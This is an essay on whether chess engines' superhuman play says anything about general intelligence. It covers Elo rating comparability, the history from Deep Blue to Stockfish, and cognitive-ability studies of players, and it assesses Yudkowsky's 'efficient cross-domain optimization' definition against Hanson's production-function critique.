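# What chess results show about general intelligence

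## Chess programs, ratings and the terms used here

A chess engine is a program that only chooses chess moves. The strongest engines have been better than every human player for about two decades, and an ordinary phone can run one. These engines cannot play draughts, which uses the same board and has simpler rules, and could not learn it even if someone showed them the rules. Any person who can beat a grandmaster can also learn draughts in an afternoon and talk about the game afterwards. This difference makes it hard to place chess engines on any ordinary scale of intelligence.

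One view is that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess really well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, meaning the ability to reach preferred outcomes in many kinds of task with few resources. Other researchers would measure intelligence over all possible environments, or by how fast a system learns something new. Some deny that any intelligence is general, including human intelligence.

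### Engines and other systems

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan divides an engine into three parts: an encoding of the rules, an evaluation function and a search. The program uses the encoding to generate legal moves. The evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop has a base value of 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, and the programmer adds or subtracts points for features such as an exposed king or a pawn close to promotion. In the newest engines, a neural network produces the score. The search works through possible sequences of moves and replies before the program chooses a move.

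Very little of a chess program would carry over to another game. The general search method would work for draughts, but a programmer would first have to write new rules and a new evaluation function. These changes would be needed even though draughts is a much easier game. As Regan notes, computer scientists have proved that draughts is a draw with best play on both sides, which nobody has done for chess.

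A domain is a kind of task with its own rules, goals and relevant knowledge, such as chess, medicine or building dams. A narrow system performs well in one domain or a few and cannot act in others. The chess engine is the standard example. A general system performs, or can learn to perform, in many different domains. The difference is a matter of degree, because no set number of domains makes a system general. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. Its developers then usually train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. They don't build it specifically for chess, but it can attempt a game.

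### Elo ratings

Chess has an unusually good measure of skill. Arpad Elo worked out his rating system in the United States in the 1950s, as Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recounts, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, has used it since 1971. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. It gets its meaning from a rule that turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

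expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1/2. With a lead of 400 rating points, the exponent is −1 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. With a lead of 800, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so the ratio is 10:1 at a lead of 400 and 100:1 at 800.

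An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 over a hundred games could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The difference matters because draws are common. CCRL (2026), a group of testers who play engines against one another, bases its blitz list on 1.96 million games, and nearly 46 per cent of them were draws.

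After an event, a player's expected scores against each opponent are added up and subtracted from the player's actual total. The rating changes by this difference multiplied by a factor called K, so it rises if the player did better than expected and falls if they did worse. FIDE makes K four times as large for beginners and young players as for anyone who has ever reached 2400, so that new ratings change faster than established ones. The predictions are decent but slightly overestimate how well favourites score. By the formula, a player with a 200-point lead should score just under 76 per cent of the points, but according to Regan the real figure is under 75.

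Chess players generally use "master" for someone with a FIDE rating of about 2200 or higher. FIDE requires a rating of 2400 for the title of international master and 2500 for grandmaster. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest FIDE rating to date, 2882, in May 2014.

### Why ratings from different pools do not match

The rating formula predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings. A club could add 500 points to every member's rating without changing any prediction about games between members. A rating of 2800 therefore measures a player's strength only relative to the others in the pool, and ratings from two pools can be compared only if enough games link them.

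Lichess, a free online chess site, tells its users that they cannot carry a rating from one site to another. Ratings for games between people at a board also differ between organisations. The English Chess Federation's *Rating FAQs* gives a formula for converting its ratings to FIDE ratings, but notes that there is no ideal fit. For English ratings up to 1750, the FIDE rating is 0.6 times the English rating plus 700, and above 1750 the two are treated as equal. By this rule, a club player rated 1500 in England would have a FIDE rating of about 1600.

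Rating scales can also differ in the size of a point. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines from controlled matches, ran bots on Lichess to compare the two scales. It found that dividing an index rating by 1.8225 and adding 987 gives a rough Lichess equivalent, so two engines 1,000 points apart on the index would be only about 550 apart on Lichess. The project calls the scales "not directly comparable".

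The link between engine ratings and human ratings is the weakest. Engines play millions of games against each other, but Regan points out that those games do not connect to the human rating system. He estimates that the number of notable games between people and computers under tournament conditions, over about forty years, is in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine. The United States federation labels a rating "provisional" when it is based on 25 games or fewer.

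The people who keep engine lists have sometimes adjusted the ratings by hand to match human ones. *Real engine ELO*, a forum thread by Pohl and Kominek, discusses the list of the SSDF, the Swedish association that began rating chess computers in the 1980s. Its maintainers lowered the whole list by 49 points in 1985 to bring it into line with human ratings. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own engine list, remembers further cuts of 100 points, though he is unsure how many, and says that computer ratings always inflate.

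Early builders of chess machines wanted to know how a machine would do against people before it had played any. They had two copies of a program play each other, with one searching deeper, and used the Elo formula to convert the score into rating points. Ken Thompson, who built the machine Belle, found a steady gain of about 200 points for each extra half-move of depth, though his later experiment with Joe Condon showed the gain shrinking beyond depth seven. In 1990 the team behind the machine Deep Thought projected a rating of 3400 for a successor that would examine a billion positions a second. The results of that successor, Deep Blue, against people put its rating hundreds of points lower, partly because it ran at about a fifth of the planned speed. Hans Berliner and his colleagues had warned, also in 1990, that such projections tend to be too high.

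Regan gets around the missing games by rating moves instead of results. He used an engine, Rybka 3, to analyse thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700, and measured how closely the moves of players at each level matched the engine's. The same comparison then gives a rating for anyone's moves, human or machine. He acknowledges that the method actually measures similarity to Rybka 3, and that it probably can't distinguish between players above a certain rating, somewhere below 3100, so it can't be used to rate today's engines.

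### From Shannon's paper to Deep Blue

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a paper on programming a computer to play chess. By the 1960s programs could beat club players. In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him in a match by 1978. Levy was not one of the very best players. His FIDE rating a few years later was 2380, well below a grandmaster's. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5, although he lost one game, the first that a master had ever lost to a computer. In 1989 he lost all four games he played against Deep Thought, a machine developed by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. Deep Thought had already become the first computer to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a regulation game.

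IBM hired two of Deep Thought's builders, and the machine developed into Deep Blue. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it 4–2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in Manhattan, played from 3 to 11 May 1997. By then it examined roughly 200 million positions a second.

Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win was narrow and came from only six games. By the Elo formula, the score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, and half a point the other way would have tied the match. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) did not think the match had shown the machine to be the better player. They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw, and he lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder on his seventh. Deep Blue had also not played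 a match against any other top grandmaster. Regan's ratings of the moves are higher for Deep Blue (2850 ± 190) than for Kasparov (2585 ± 260), but the ranges overlap, and the ratings depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves.

Much of the press treated the result as a judgment on human intelligence. Schaeffer and Plaat relate that the talk-show hosts David Letterman and Jay Leno joked about what Deep Blue still could not do, such as jump over a fence. Their jokes were closer to the puzzle about draughts than most of the serious coverage was.

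### Engines and people today

The doubts about 1997 did not last. In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters, 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against human players. Engines have kept improving. Regan cites an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years before, even though the older engine ran on hardware fifty times as fast.

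Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), a Bulgarian report on FIDE's December 2026 rating list, puts Carlsen first among human players with 2804 and the American Fabiano Caruana second with 2792. Carlsen was not the world champion. Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov were playing for the title that month.

Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is at or near the top of the engine lists. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), the February update of a long-running engine list, rated version 18 at 3612 on a single processor. CCRL's May blitz list ranked the older version 17.1 first, at 3792 on eight processors. These ratings are 808 and 988 points above Carlsen's. If the engine lists used the same scale as human ratings, he could expect to score one point in about 106 games by the first gap and one in about 296 by the second.

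Engine ratings are not equivalent to human ratings, and they also differ from one engine list to another. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for chess variants with altered starting positions. Each rating only places Stockfish among the engines on that list, so a gap of nearly 500 points between a variant list and the ordinary chess list does not show that it is weaker at ordinary chess. CCRL's testers were only starting to rate its successor, Stockfish 19, in September 2026. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, but that gain comes from games between two engines and may be larger or smaller against a person.

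Chess engines are certainly stronger than the best human players, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Games against people would hardly settle it, since the expected scores for a lead of 800 rating points and one of 1,000 differ by less than one point in a hundred games, and no grandmaster would play the several hundred games needed to tell them apart. Thinking time may give a better idea of the gap. When the Stockfish team released version 11 in 2020, it estimated that the program, on a modern four-core processor, could play level with the human champion while using a thousandth of his time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate does not come from a match, and the program has become considerably stronger since.

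## The view that strong chess requires general intelligence

In the early decades of computing, many people who thought about chess machines expected that a very strong one would need abilities beyond chess. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" in a 1958 paper. They wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They meant that builders would have to find out how people think before they could make a machine play well. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits both phrases to a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase, but they go back to the 1958 paper.

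In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and as temperamental as people. If someone offered such a program a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Hofstadter called this speculation and warned that he might change his mind. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means looking at a task from outside instead of only working within its rules. He thought a program would need this ability to beat everyone, and that nobody could then confine it to chess.

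In 1989, just after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Garry Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). He thought that was impossible, so he inferred that no computer could beat the champion.

### Why the inference looked sound

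It was clear from the start that no machine could play chess by calculating every possible sequence of moves. Ensmenger puts a typical master game at 84 half-moves, with an average of 38 legal moves to choose from each time. That makes 38^84 possible sequences, a number with 133 digits. A program has to leave out nearly all of them, and the natural way was to pick out the few moves worth considering, as people do. Claude Shannon preferred a program of this kind. He also described a cruder one that would examine every move to a fixed depth, but he expected it to be slow and to play badly. If he had been right, a machine could have become strong only by judging well what matters in a position, and it was easy to suppose that such judgment would be useful outside chess.

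Research on human players also supported this view. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud over positions from tournament games. Hoekenga reports that masters and grandmasters went straight to the better moves, though they analysed no more possibilities than the players just below them.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) also reports that chess players score half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability. This gap alone does not show that ability makes people better at chess, because able people may be more likely to take up the game. A more useful test is whether stronger players score higher than weaker ones.

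*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combines the 19 studies of this relationship that met its criteria, covering 26 separate samples and 1,779 people. In the table, fluid reasoning means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The last column is the squared correlation, the share of the differences in chess skill that the measure accounts for.

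| Measure | Correlation with chess skill | Share of differences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 6% |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.24 | 6% |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 6% |
| Comprehension and knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Fluid reasoning, unranked players | 0.32 | 10% |
| Fluid reasoning, ranked players | 0.14 | 2% |
| Fluid reasoning, samples of young people | 0.32 | 10% |
| Fluid reasoning, samples of adults | 0.11 | 1% |

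Numerical ability had the strongest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35. Visuospatial ability had a correlation of only 0.13, though many people would guess it matters most for chess. The correlation for full-scale IQ was 0.10 and not statistically significant. However, that figure comes from only six results and was pulled down by one elite group of young players with a strong negative correlation. Without that group, it rises to 0.24, the same as the average for the four separate abilities.

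So the link is real, which contradicts the 2007 claim by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his co-authors that IQ and expert performance in chess do not correlate at all. But it is weak, and very weak among serious players. If ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, as the Elo system assumes, a correlation of 0.14 means that a ranked player one standard deviation above the others in fluid reasoning would on average be rated about 28 points higher. By the Elo formula, that gives an expected score of 54 per cent against an average opponent.

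The true correlation for ranked players may be somewhat higher, because their ratings were bunched more closely together than usual and a narrow range tends to shrink a correlation. Burgoyne and colleagues also warn that they could not separate age from skill, since all the adults in these samples were ranked and most of the young people were not. The studies measured chess skill differently for the two groups, using ratings for all the ranked players and, in every study but one, a chess test for the unranked players. The drop from 0.32 to 0.14 could therefore have several causes.

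### Why it fails for machines

Even a much stronger correlation would not have supported the prediction about machines. The correlation holds among people because they all play chess with the same kind of brain, which they also use for everything else. Someone with a good memory, for example, has it both at the chessboard and at work. But a programmer can leave out of a chess program whatever does not help it choose a move, and then its skill at chess is not connected to any other ability.

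Study is the closest human equivalent to building a machine specifically for chess. Neil Charness, a psychologist, followed one player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. According to Hoekenga, the player analysed positions no more extensively at the end than at the beginning, but he knew far more about chess. If much of a master's advantage is such knowledge, that would help explain why reasoning ability is such a weak predictor of skill among ranked players. It would also mean that a good part of chess skill was already specific to chess before any machine had it.

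Deep Blue was the clearest counterexample. The computer scientist Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the machine's first match with Kasparov, in 1996, calls Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved", even though Kasparov won that match. Deep Blue could only produce the next move, and could not talk about poetry or even chess. It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is.

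Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weakness and steering towards it, which is the kind of jump out of the system that Hofstadter had written about. Davis allowed that a later program might beat people despite this, and one soon did, in the 1997 rematch. He held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptive than one who cannot. That may well be true, but after 1997 the chess results were no longer evidence for it.

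Hofstadter quickly gave up the part about chess. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won the opening game of the first match, he told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could get round deep thinking in chess, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In 2007 he admitted that he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the world champion. He denied that such a program had any intelligence. Later he asked an interviewer, in effect, what anyone had learned from Deep Blue's playing good chess.

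His original argument depended on two claims. The first was that a program must be able to look at a task from outside to beat everyone at chess, and the second was that a program with this ability would not limit itself to one game. Deep Blue showed that the first claim was false, but it did not test the second because it never had the ability.

### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had the more modest hope that chess would be as useful to AI research as the fruit fly *Drosophila* had been to early genetics. He took the comparison from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence when he had to justify the expensive computer time he was using on the game in 1965. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) points out that fruit flies are less useful than elephants but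 easier to study, because a generation takes two weeks and a bottle holds a thousand of them. Chess was also convenient for research, because a program could be compared with people at every level of skill and different positions called for different kinds of thinking.

McCarthy did not believe that only a generally intelligent machine could win. In the same draft he thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would beat the world champion within ten years, and he was right. He complained that this would teach researchers very little. Since the 1950s and 1960s, the best results had come from attention to chess-specific detail and more powerful computers. He blamed funders for wanting quick returns, but he also blamed the field itself. Computer chess had become a sport and a small commercial business. Its tournament calendar rewarded improvements within one to three years,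 and both the sport and the business encouraged people to keep their methods secret.

In a later text, reprinted in Boylston Chess Club's *Artificial Intelligence & Chess* (2004), McCarthy compared computer chess research to geneticists organising fruit fly races after 1910 and breeding flies to win them. He wrote that the programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". Ensmenger, a historian, similarly argues that the methods that won tournaments drew researchers away from ideas that might have worked more widely, and writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

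Anthony Cozzie, who was also in computer chess, called McCarthy simply wrong in a reply recorded in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cozzie argued that a human player's brain matches the position loosely against several hundred thousand stored ones, and that this takes far more computation than an engine's search. The two men were counting different things. A person certainly looks at far fewer positions than an engine, but nobody knows how to measure the brain's work on each one in comparable units. McCarthy's point about science holds whoever is right about computation, because researchers could still learn nothing about other kinds of thinking from a program that uses little of it.

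His remedy is harder to defend. He wanted tournaments in which judges would choose critical positions and see which programs could solve them by examining the fewest moves. These contests would have rewarded selective search, but programmers could have achieved that by adding chess-specific knowledge, which would have produced a more elegant but still narrow system. Fruit flies were useful to geneticists because they pass on their genes in largely the same way as other animals. Whether chess could be as useful to AI depended on how much chess programs had in common with other kinds of thinking, and different tournament rules would not have guaranteed any overlap.

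### The complaint about moving goalposts

Some people regard the argument that chess doesn't require general intelligence as an excuse. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed in 2004 that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the problem as evidence of intelligence. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had similarly noticed that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. Chess is the usual example. People considered it the height of human intellect until a machine could play it well, and then they dismissed it as arithmetic. If people respond like this every time, no achievement can refute the claim that machines lack intelligence.

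The reply is that people had valued chess as a sign of other abilities, and those abilities did not appear. Hofstadter in 1979 expected a strong chess program to converse about poetry, and Kasparov in 1989 expected one to write plays and know history, both well before the result. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter*, says the winning machine could not even play draughts. In his view, people have repeatedly been surprised by how much AI can do without being generally intelligent. When a sign appears without the thing it was supposed to indicate, people ought to stop relying on it, as a doctor would with a blood test that kept coming back positive in healthy patients.

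Before there was any chess program to argue about, Shannon wrote in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950) that solving this problem would force people either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". He did not say which response would be right.

The timing also fits the reply fairly well. Researchers had lost much of their interest in chess while the human champion was still winning. In *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a paper for an AI conference in Sydney, specialists in computer chess noted that the AI community did not seem to appreciate their field. They attributed this partly to the success of brute force, which left little reason to work on anything else. Programs had reached grandmaster level by then, so someone who thinks the goalposts were moved could say that this had merely started early. But AI researchers could already see that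 the programs were getting stronger through brute force rather than general intelligence.

This justifies dropping chess as a test of general intelligence, but not everything that people said afterwards. In 1996, Hofstadter moved his hopes to music and literature, which he said needed a soul, and said it would be terrible if a computer created either at an artistic level. He repeated the old mistake of picking something that people do with their whole minds and assuming that a machine would have to do it the same way. In 2007, he denied that a chess program had any intelligence, complaining that it had nothing like human thoughts. That is an objection to how the program works, and it would apply however many tasks the program could do.

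## The view that intelligence is efficient optimisation across domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a definition of intelligence in a series of blog posts in 2008. It depends only on what a system achieves, in how many kinds of task, and with what resources, so Hofstadter's complaint is irrelevant under it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) rebuilds the definition in three steps and uses Deep Blue as an example in two of them.

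### Steering, breadth and cost

He starts with optimisation power, the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and need not involve any wish or feeling. Deep Blue's programmers gave it an ordering with wins above draws and draws above losses. The machine steered the board towards a win while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection is also an optimiser in this sense, because it produces DNA that is far better at getting itself copied than a random string would be.

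It is often easier to predict where an optimiser will end up than how it will get there. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a foreign city, when you know the destination but none of the turns. He says that Deep Blue's programmers could likewise predict that it would win but not which moves it would make, since predicting the moves would have required them to play as well as the machine. The 1997 result was less certain than this suggests, but we can predict that Stockfish will beat a club player without being able to list its moves.

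Yudkowsky holds that a system needs power in more than one domain to count as intelligent. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build the other's structure. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue is like the bee and the beaver because it only played chess, whereas people can work in many domains and learn new ones.

Yudkowsky added the condition about resources because of natural selection. It works across domains different enough to produce both the bee and the beaver, so a definition based only on power and breadth would make it highly intelligent. But it is extremely slow. Yudkowsky estimates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. In *Economic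 Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he claims that human engineers would produce far better things than biology has if they also had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. With the resource condition, his full definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the institute where Yudkowsky works, has a different argument for counting resources. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser writes in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve his goals in many more situations, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. He therefore measures intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Similarly, a chess program plays better on a faster computer with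 the same code.

### Optimisation counted in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to put a number on the steering. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

bits = −log2(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

The fraction is the chance that a random choice would have done as well, and each additional bit halves it. A one-in-1,024 result is worth 10 bits and a one-in-a-million result about 20. The number of bits depends on this chance and not on how much the result matters, so setting a two-way switch to the preferred side is worth one bit even if, as in Yudkowsky's example, the switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed.

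Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves and only one of them wins. Finding that move is worth 5 bits, because only 1/32 of the moves win. An engine and a grandmaster who both find it get 5 bits each, regardless of how they found it or whether it was an obvious checkmate or a quiet move whose point appeared ten moves later.

Yudkowsky notes that we give little credit to a solution that seems obvious, because our minds produce it without apparent effort. We can allow for this by comparing a move with the choices of a more capable baseline instead of random ones. If a club player would find the winning move half the time, the fraction is 1/2, and finding the move is worth only 1 bit. If the baseline is a grandmaster who always finds it, finding it is worth 0 bits. Yudkowsky thinks people say that AI has made no progress partly because they take what any human can do as the starting point,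 so a machine that falls short of it looks stupid even if it does much better than random.

For whole games, Elo ratings can supply the baseline. Ignoring draws, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win one game in 11, so beating that opponent counts as −log2(1/11), or about 3.5 bits, relative to that player. If the baseline player is rated 800 points below the opponent, the chance of winning is one in 101 and a win counts as about 6.7 bits. Each further 400 points adds a little over three bits. A number of bits, like a rating, therefore means nothing unless the comparison is specified.

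Chess suits this measure unusually well, because anyone can count the legal moves and everyone knows the goal. Dam-building is harder to measure, because nobody can list all the possible dams and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each kind. Yudkowsky admits that we will never calculate the measure for the vast majority of real problems. He offers it as a standard to approximate, like the exact laws of probability.

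### Dividing by resources

Suppose the engine and the grandmaster each took a minute to find the winning move. The grandmaster looked at 60 positions, and the engine, running at Deep Blue's speed, looked at 12 billion. Per position, the grandmaster gained 1/12 of a bit and the engine less than a billionth of a bit, so the grandmaster was 200 million times as efficient. Per second, they each gained 1/12 of a bit, so they were equally efficient. Their relative efficiency therefore depends on whether we divide by positions or by seconds.

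Dividing bits by the resources used has other odd results. A player who takes one second to pick any of the 16 better moves scores one bit, which is twelve times the grandmaster's rate, but will usually miss the win. If we doubled the engine's hardware and it still took a minute to find the same move, its bits per operation would halve, so by this measure the extra hardware would have made it less intelligent.

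Muehlhauser's ratio would also fall sharply if he spent all ten billion dollars on slightly better outcomes. He could avoid this by counting only the resources a task requires, not everything a person owns or spends. But then we would need to know the minimum each system needed, which is much harder to observe than what it used.

### How much computing Deep Blue used

Deciding what to count is no easier for a real machine. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that Deep Blue ran on 11.8 billion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec says in *ROBOT* (1998) that Deep Blue's chips processed chess moves like a computer carrying out 3 trillion instructions a second, a figure about 250 times as large.

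Yudkowsky's figure probably comes, with a digit missing, from *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, Deep Blue's entry in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers. The entry gives 11.38 billion. This is how fast the machine's general-purpose processors could solve a large system of linear equations, a test that could not use its special chess chips. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed those chips, says in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that the software on the general-purpose processors handled less than one per cent of the positions, leaving the rest to the chips.

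The chips were so unlike an ordinary processor that counting their instructions makes little sense, so Hsu and Moravec both estimated how many instructions a second a general-purpose computer would need to imitate them. Hsu allowed 40,000 instructions per position, which comes to 8 trillion a second at 200 million positions a second. If every chip had run at full speed all the time, his total would have been 40 trillion. He first gives 40,000 as a maximum but then uses it as an average, so both totals are probably too high. Moravec's estimate of 3 trillion a second implies 15,000 instructions per position. Measured in the chips' own clock cycles, the figure is only about ten per position, because their circuits did many things at once.

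Yudkowsky used his figure to argue that chess programs had recently improved much faster than the hardware. He gave Deep Blue a rating of around 2700 and compared it with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3202 on an Intel computer that he credited with 2.4 billion floating-point operations a second. That number also looks wrong, because it matches the clock speed of the computer's processor, which had four cores, each able to do several operations in a cycle.

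Yudkowsky's conclusion holds despite both mistakes. Even on the generous assumption that all four cores carried out four instructions in every cycle, Rybka would have had fewer than 40 billion instructions a second. That is a little over one per cent of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, so the programs had improved even more than his numbers imply. However, the two ratings come from different pools, so the gain of 500 points is uncertain.

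Deep Blue and Kasparov played at nearly the same level in 1997, so which was more efficient depends on which used fewer resources. Moravec estimates that a computer would need to carry out 100 trillion instructions a second to imitate a human brain, but that people manage less than one a second if they try to calculate as a general-purpose computer does. Yudkowsky puts the brain's power consumption at 20 watts, and Hsu gives about one watt for each of Deep Blue's 480 chips.

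| Resource counted | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Same limit | Same limit | Neither |
| Positions examined | A few a second at most | 200 million a second | Kasparov |
| Instructions needed to imitate the player | 100 trillion a second | 3 trillion a second | Deep Blue, by about 33 times |
| General-purpose calculating speed | Under 1 instruction a second | 1 billion instructions a second | Kasparov, by over a billion times |
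| Power | 20 watts for the brain | 480 watts for the chess chips alone | Kasparov, by at least 24 times |

The ranking by power has reversed since then, because today's engines can win on a phone, which runs on a few watts.

The row on imitation is unfair to Kasparov in that it counts his whole brain. Moravec thinks Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with about 3 per cent efficiency. Counting only that share would put him level with Deep Blue. Most of the other 97 per cent presumably supported seeing, speaking, walking and everything else that Deep Blue could not do. Moravec notes that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, but can be reprogrammed when the task changes. Measuring efficiency on a single task will therefore tend to rank the narrow system higher, because it treats the resources needed for the breadth that Yudkowsky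 requires as waste.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that dividing by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. For a chess engine, it might give the rating for every combination of thinking time, hardware and program. It could then show how fast the rating rises with more thinking time, faster hardware or a better program.

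Chess results support Hanson here. Hsu reports that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a program on a personal computer in blitz and other fast games but beat it 1.5–0.5 at the normal speed. Eight games are not many, but they fit an earlier pattern. A computer first beat a grandmaster at blitz in 1977 and took another 11 years to do it in a regulation game. A single efficiency figure for each player could not explain why the winner changed with the time limit, but a curve for each showing strength at different thinking times could, because the two curves would cross.

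Yudkowsky conceded most of this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* He called the division "a very naive method" and said he meant it mainly as a reminder to pay attention to resources. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because random guessing would take about a trillion tries to get 40 bits and about a trillion trillion to get 80.

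He was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked. Two versions of Stockfish on the same processor can be ranked, but Kasparov and Deep Blue probably can't, because time was the only resource they had in common.

He also objected to Hanson's proposal. A rate of change still divides output by input, only in smaller steps. Production functions work best when units are interchangeable, like tonnes of steel, but two copies of an essay are worth about as much as one. Economists can use market prices to compare unlike things, but those prices depend on the judgment of the people who trade, so we can't use them to measure those people's intelligence. We also can't work out what resources are worth by watching how a mind divides them up. If it prefers two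 units of processing to one unit of memory, the memory may really be worth less than the processing, or the mind may be bad at using memory.

These are serious difficulties for a general theory of minds, but chess avoids most of them. The output is a score, and the main inputs are time and hardware, which people buy by the unit. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested describing how chess programs improve as a function of computing resources and engineering time, which is very close to what Hanson had asked for.

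### Power or efficiency

In ordinary speech, the more intelligent system is the one that can solve harder problems, however many resources it uses. If a program on a supercomputer reasoned as well as a ten-year-old, and another on a phone reasoned as well as a nine-year-old with a thousandth of the resources, most people would call the supercomputer's program more intelligent. The phone's program would almost certainly score higher on Muehlhauser's formula.

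Muehlhauser answers that the mismatch doesn't matter. He suggests avoiding the word "intelligence", as in the party game Taboo, where players have to describe a word without saying it. He will say "efficient cross-domain optimization" instead, so nobody's preferred meaning of "intelligence" can affect his argument. Anyone interested only in what a system can bring about can talk about its optimisation power, as Yudkowsky recommends, without considering the resources it uses.

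This is a good way to stop two people from arguing about a word, but it limits what the definition can settle. Someone could agree that Deep Blue lacked efficient cross-domain optimisation and still think it was intelligent in the ordinary sense, which is what newspapers were debating in 1997.

Another option is to drop the division and make efficiency part of the goal. Tournament chess already does this for time, because a player who runs out of time usually loses, but not for other resources. Under the match rules, IBM could use as many chips as it liked without penalty.

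### Rare outcomes and solved games

In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader called Toby compared producing ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours are the same with producing ten million that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, so a solution counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Millions of times as many strings make a nice song, so the song counts as fewer bits. But producing the song takes far more work than producing the alternating digits, which takes only a few lines of code.

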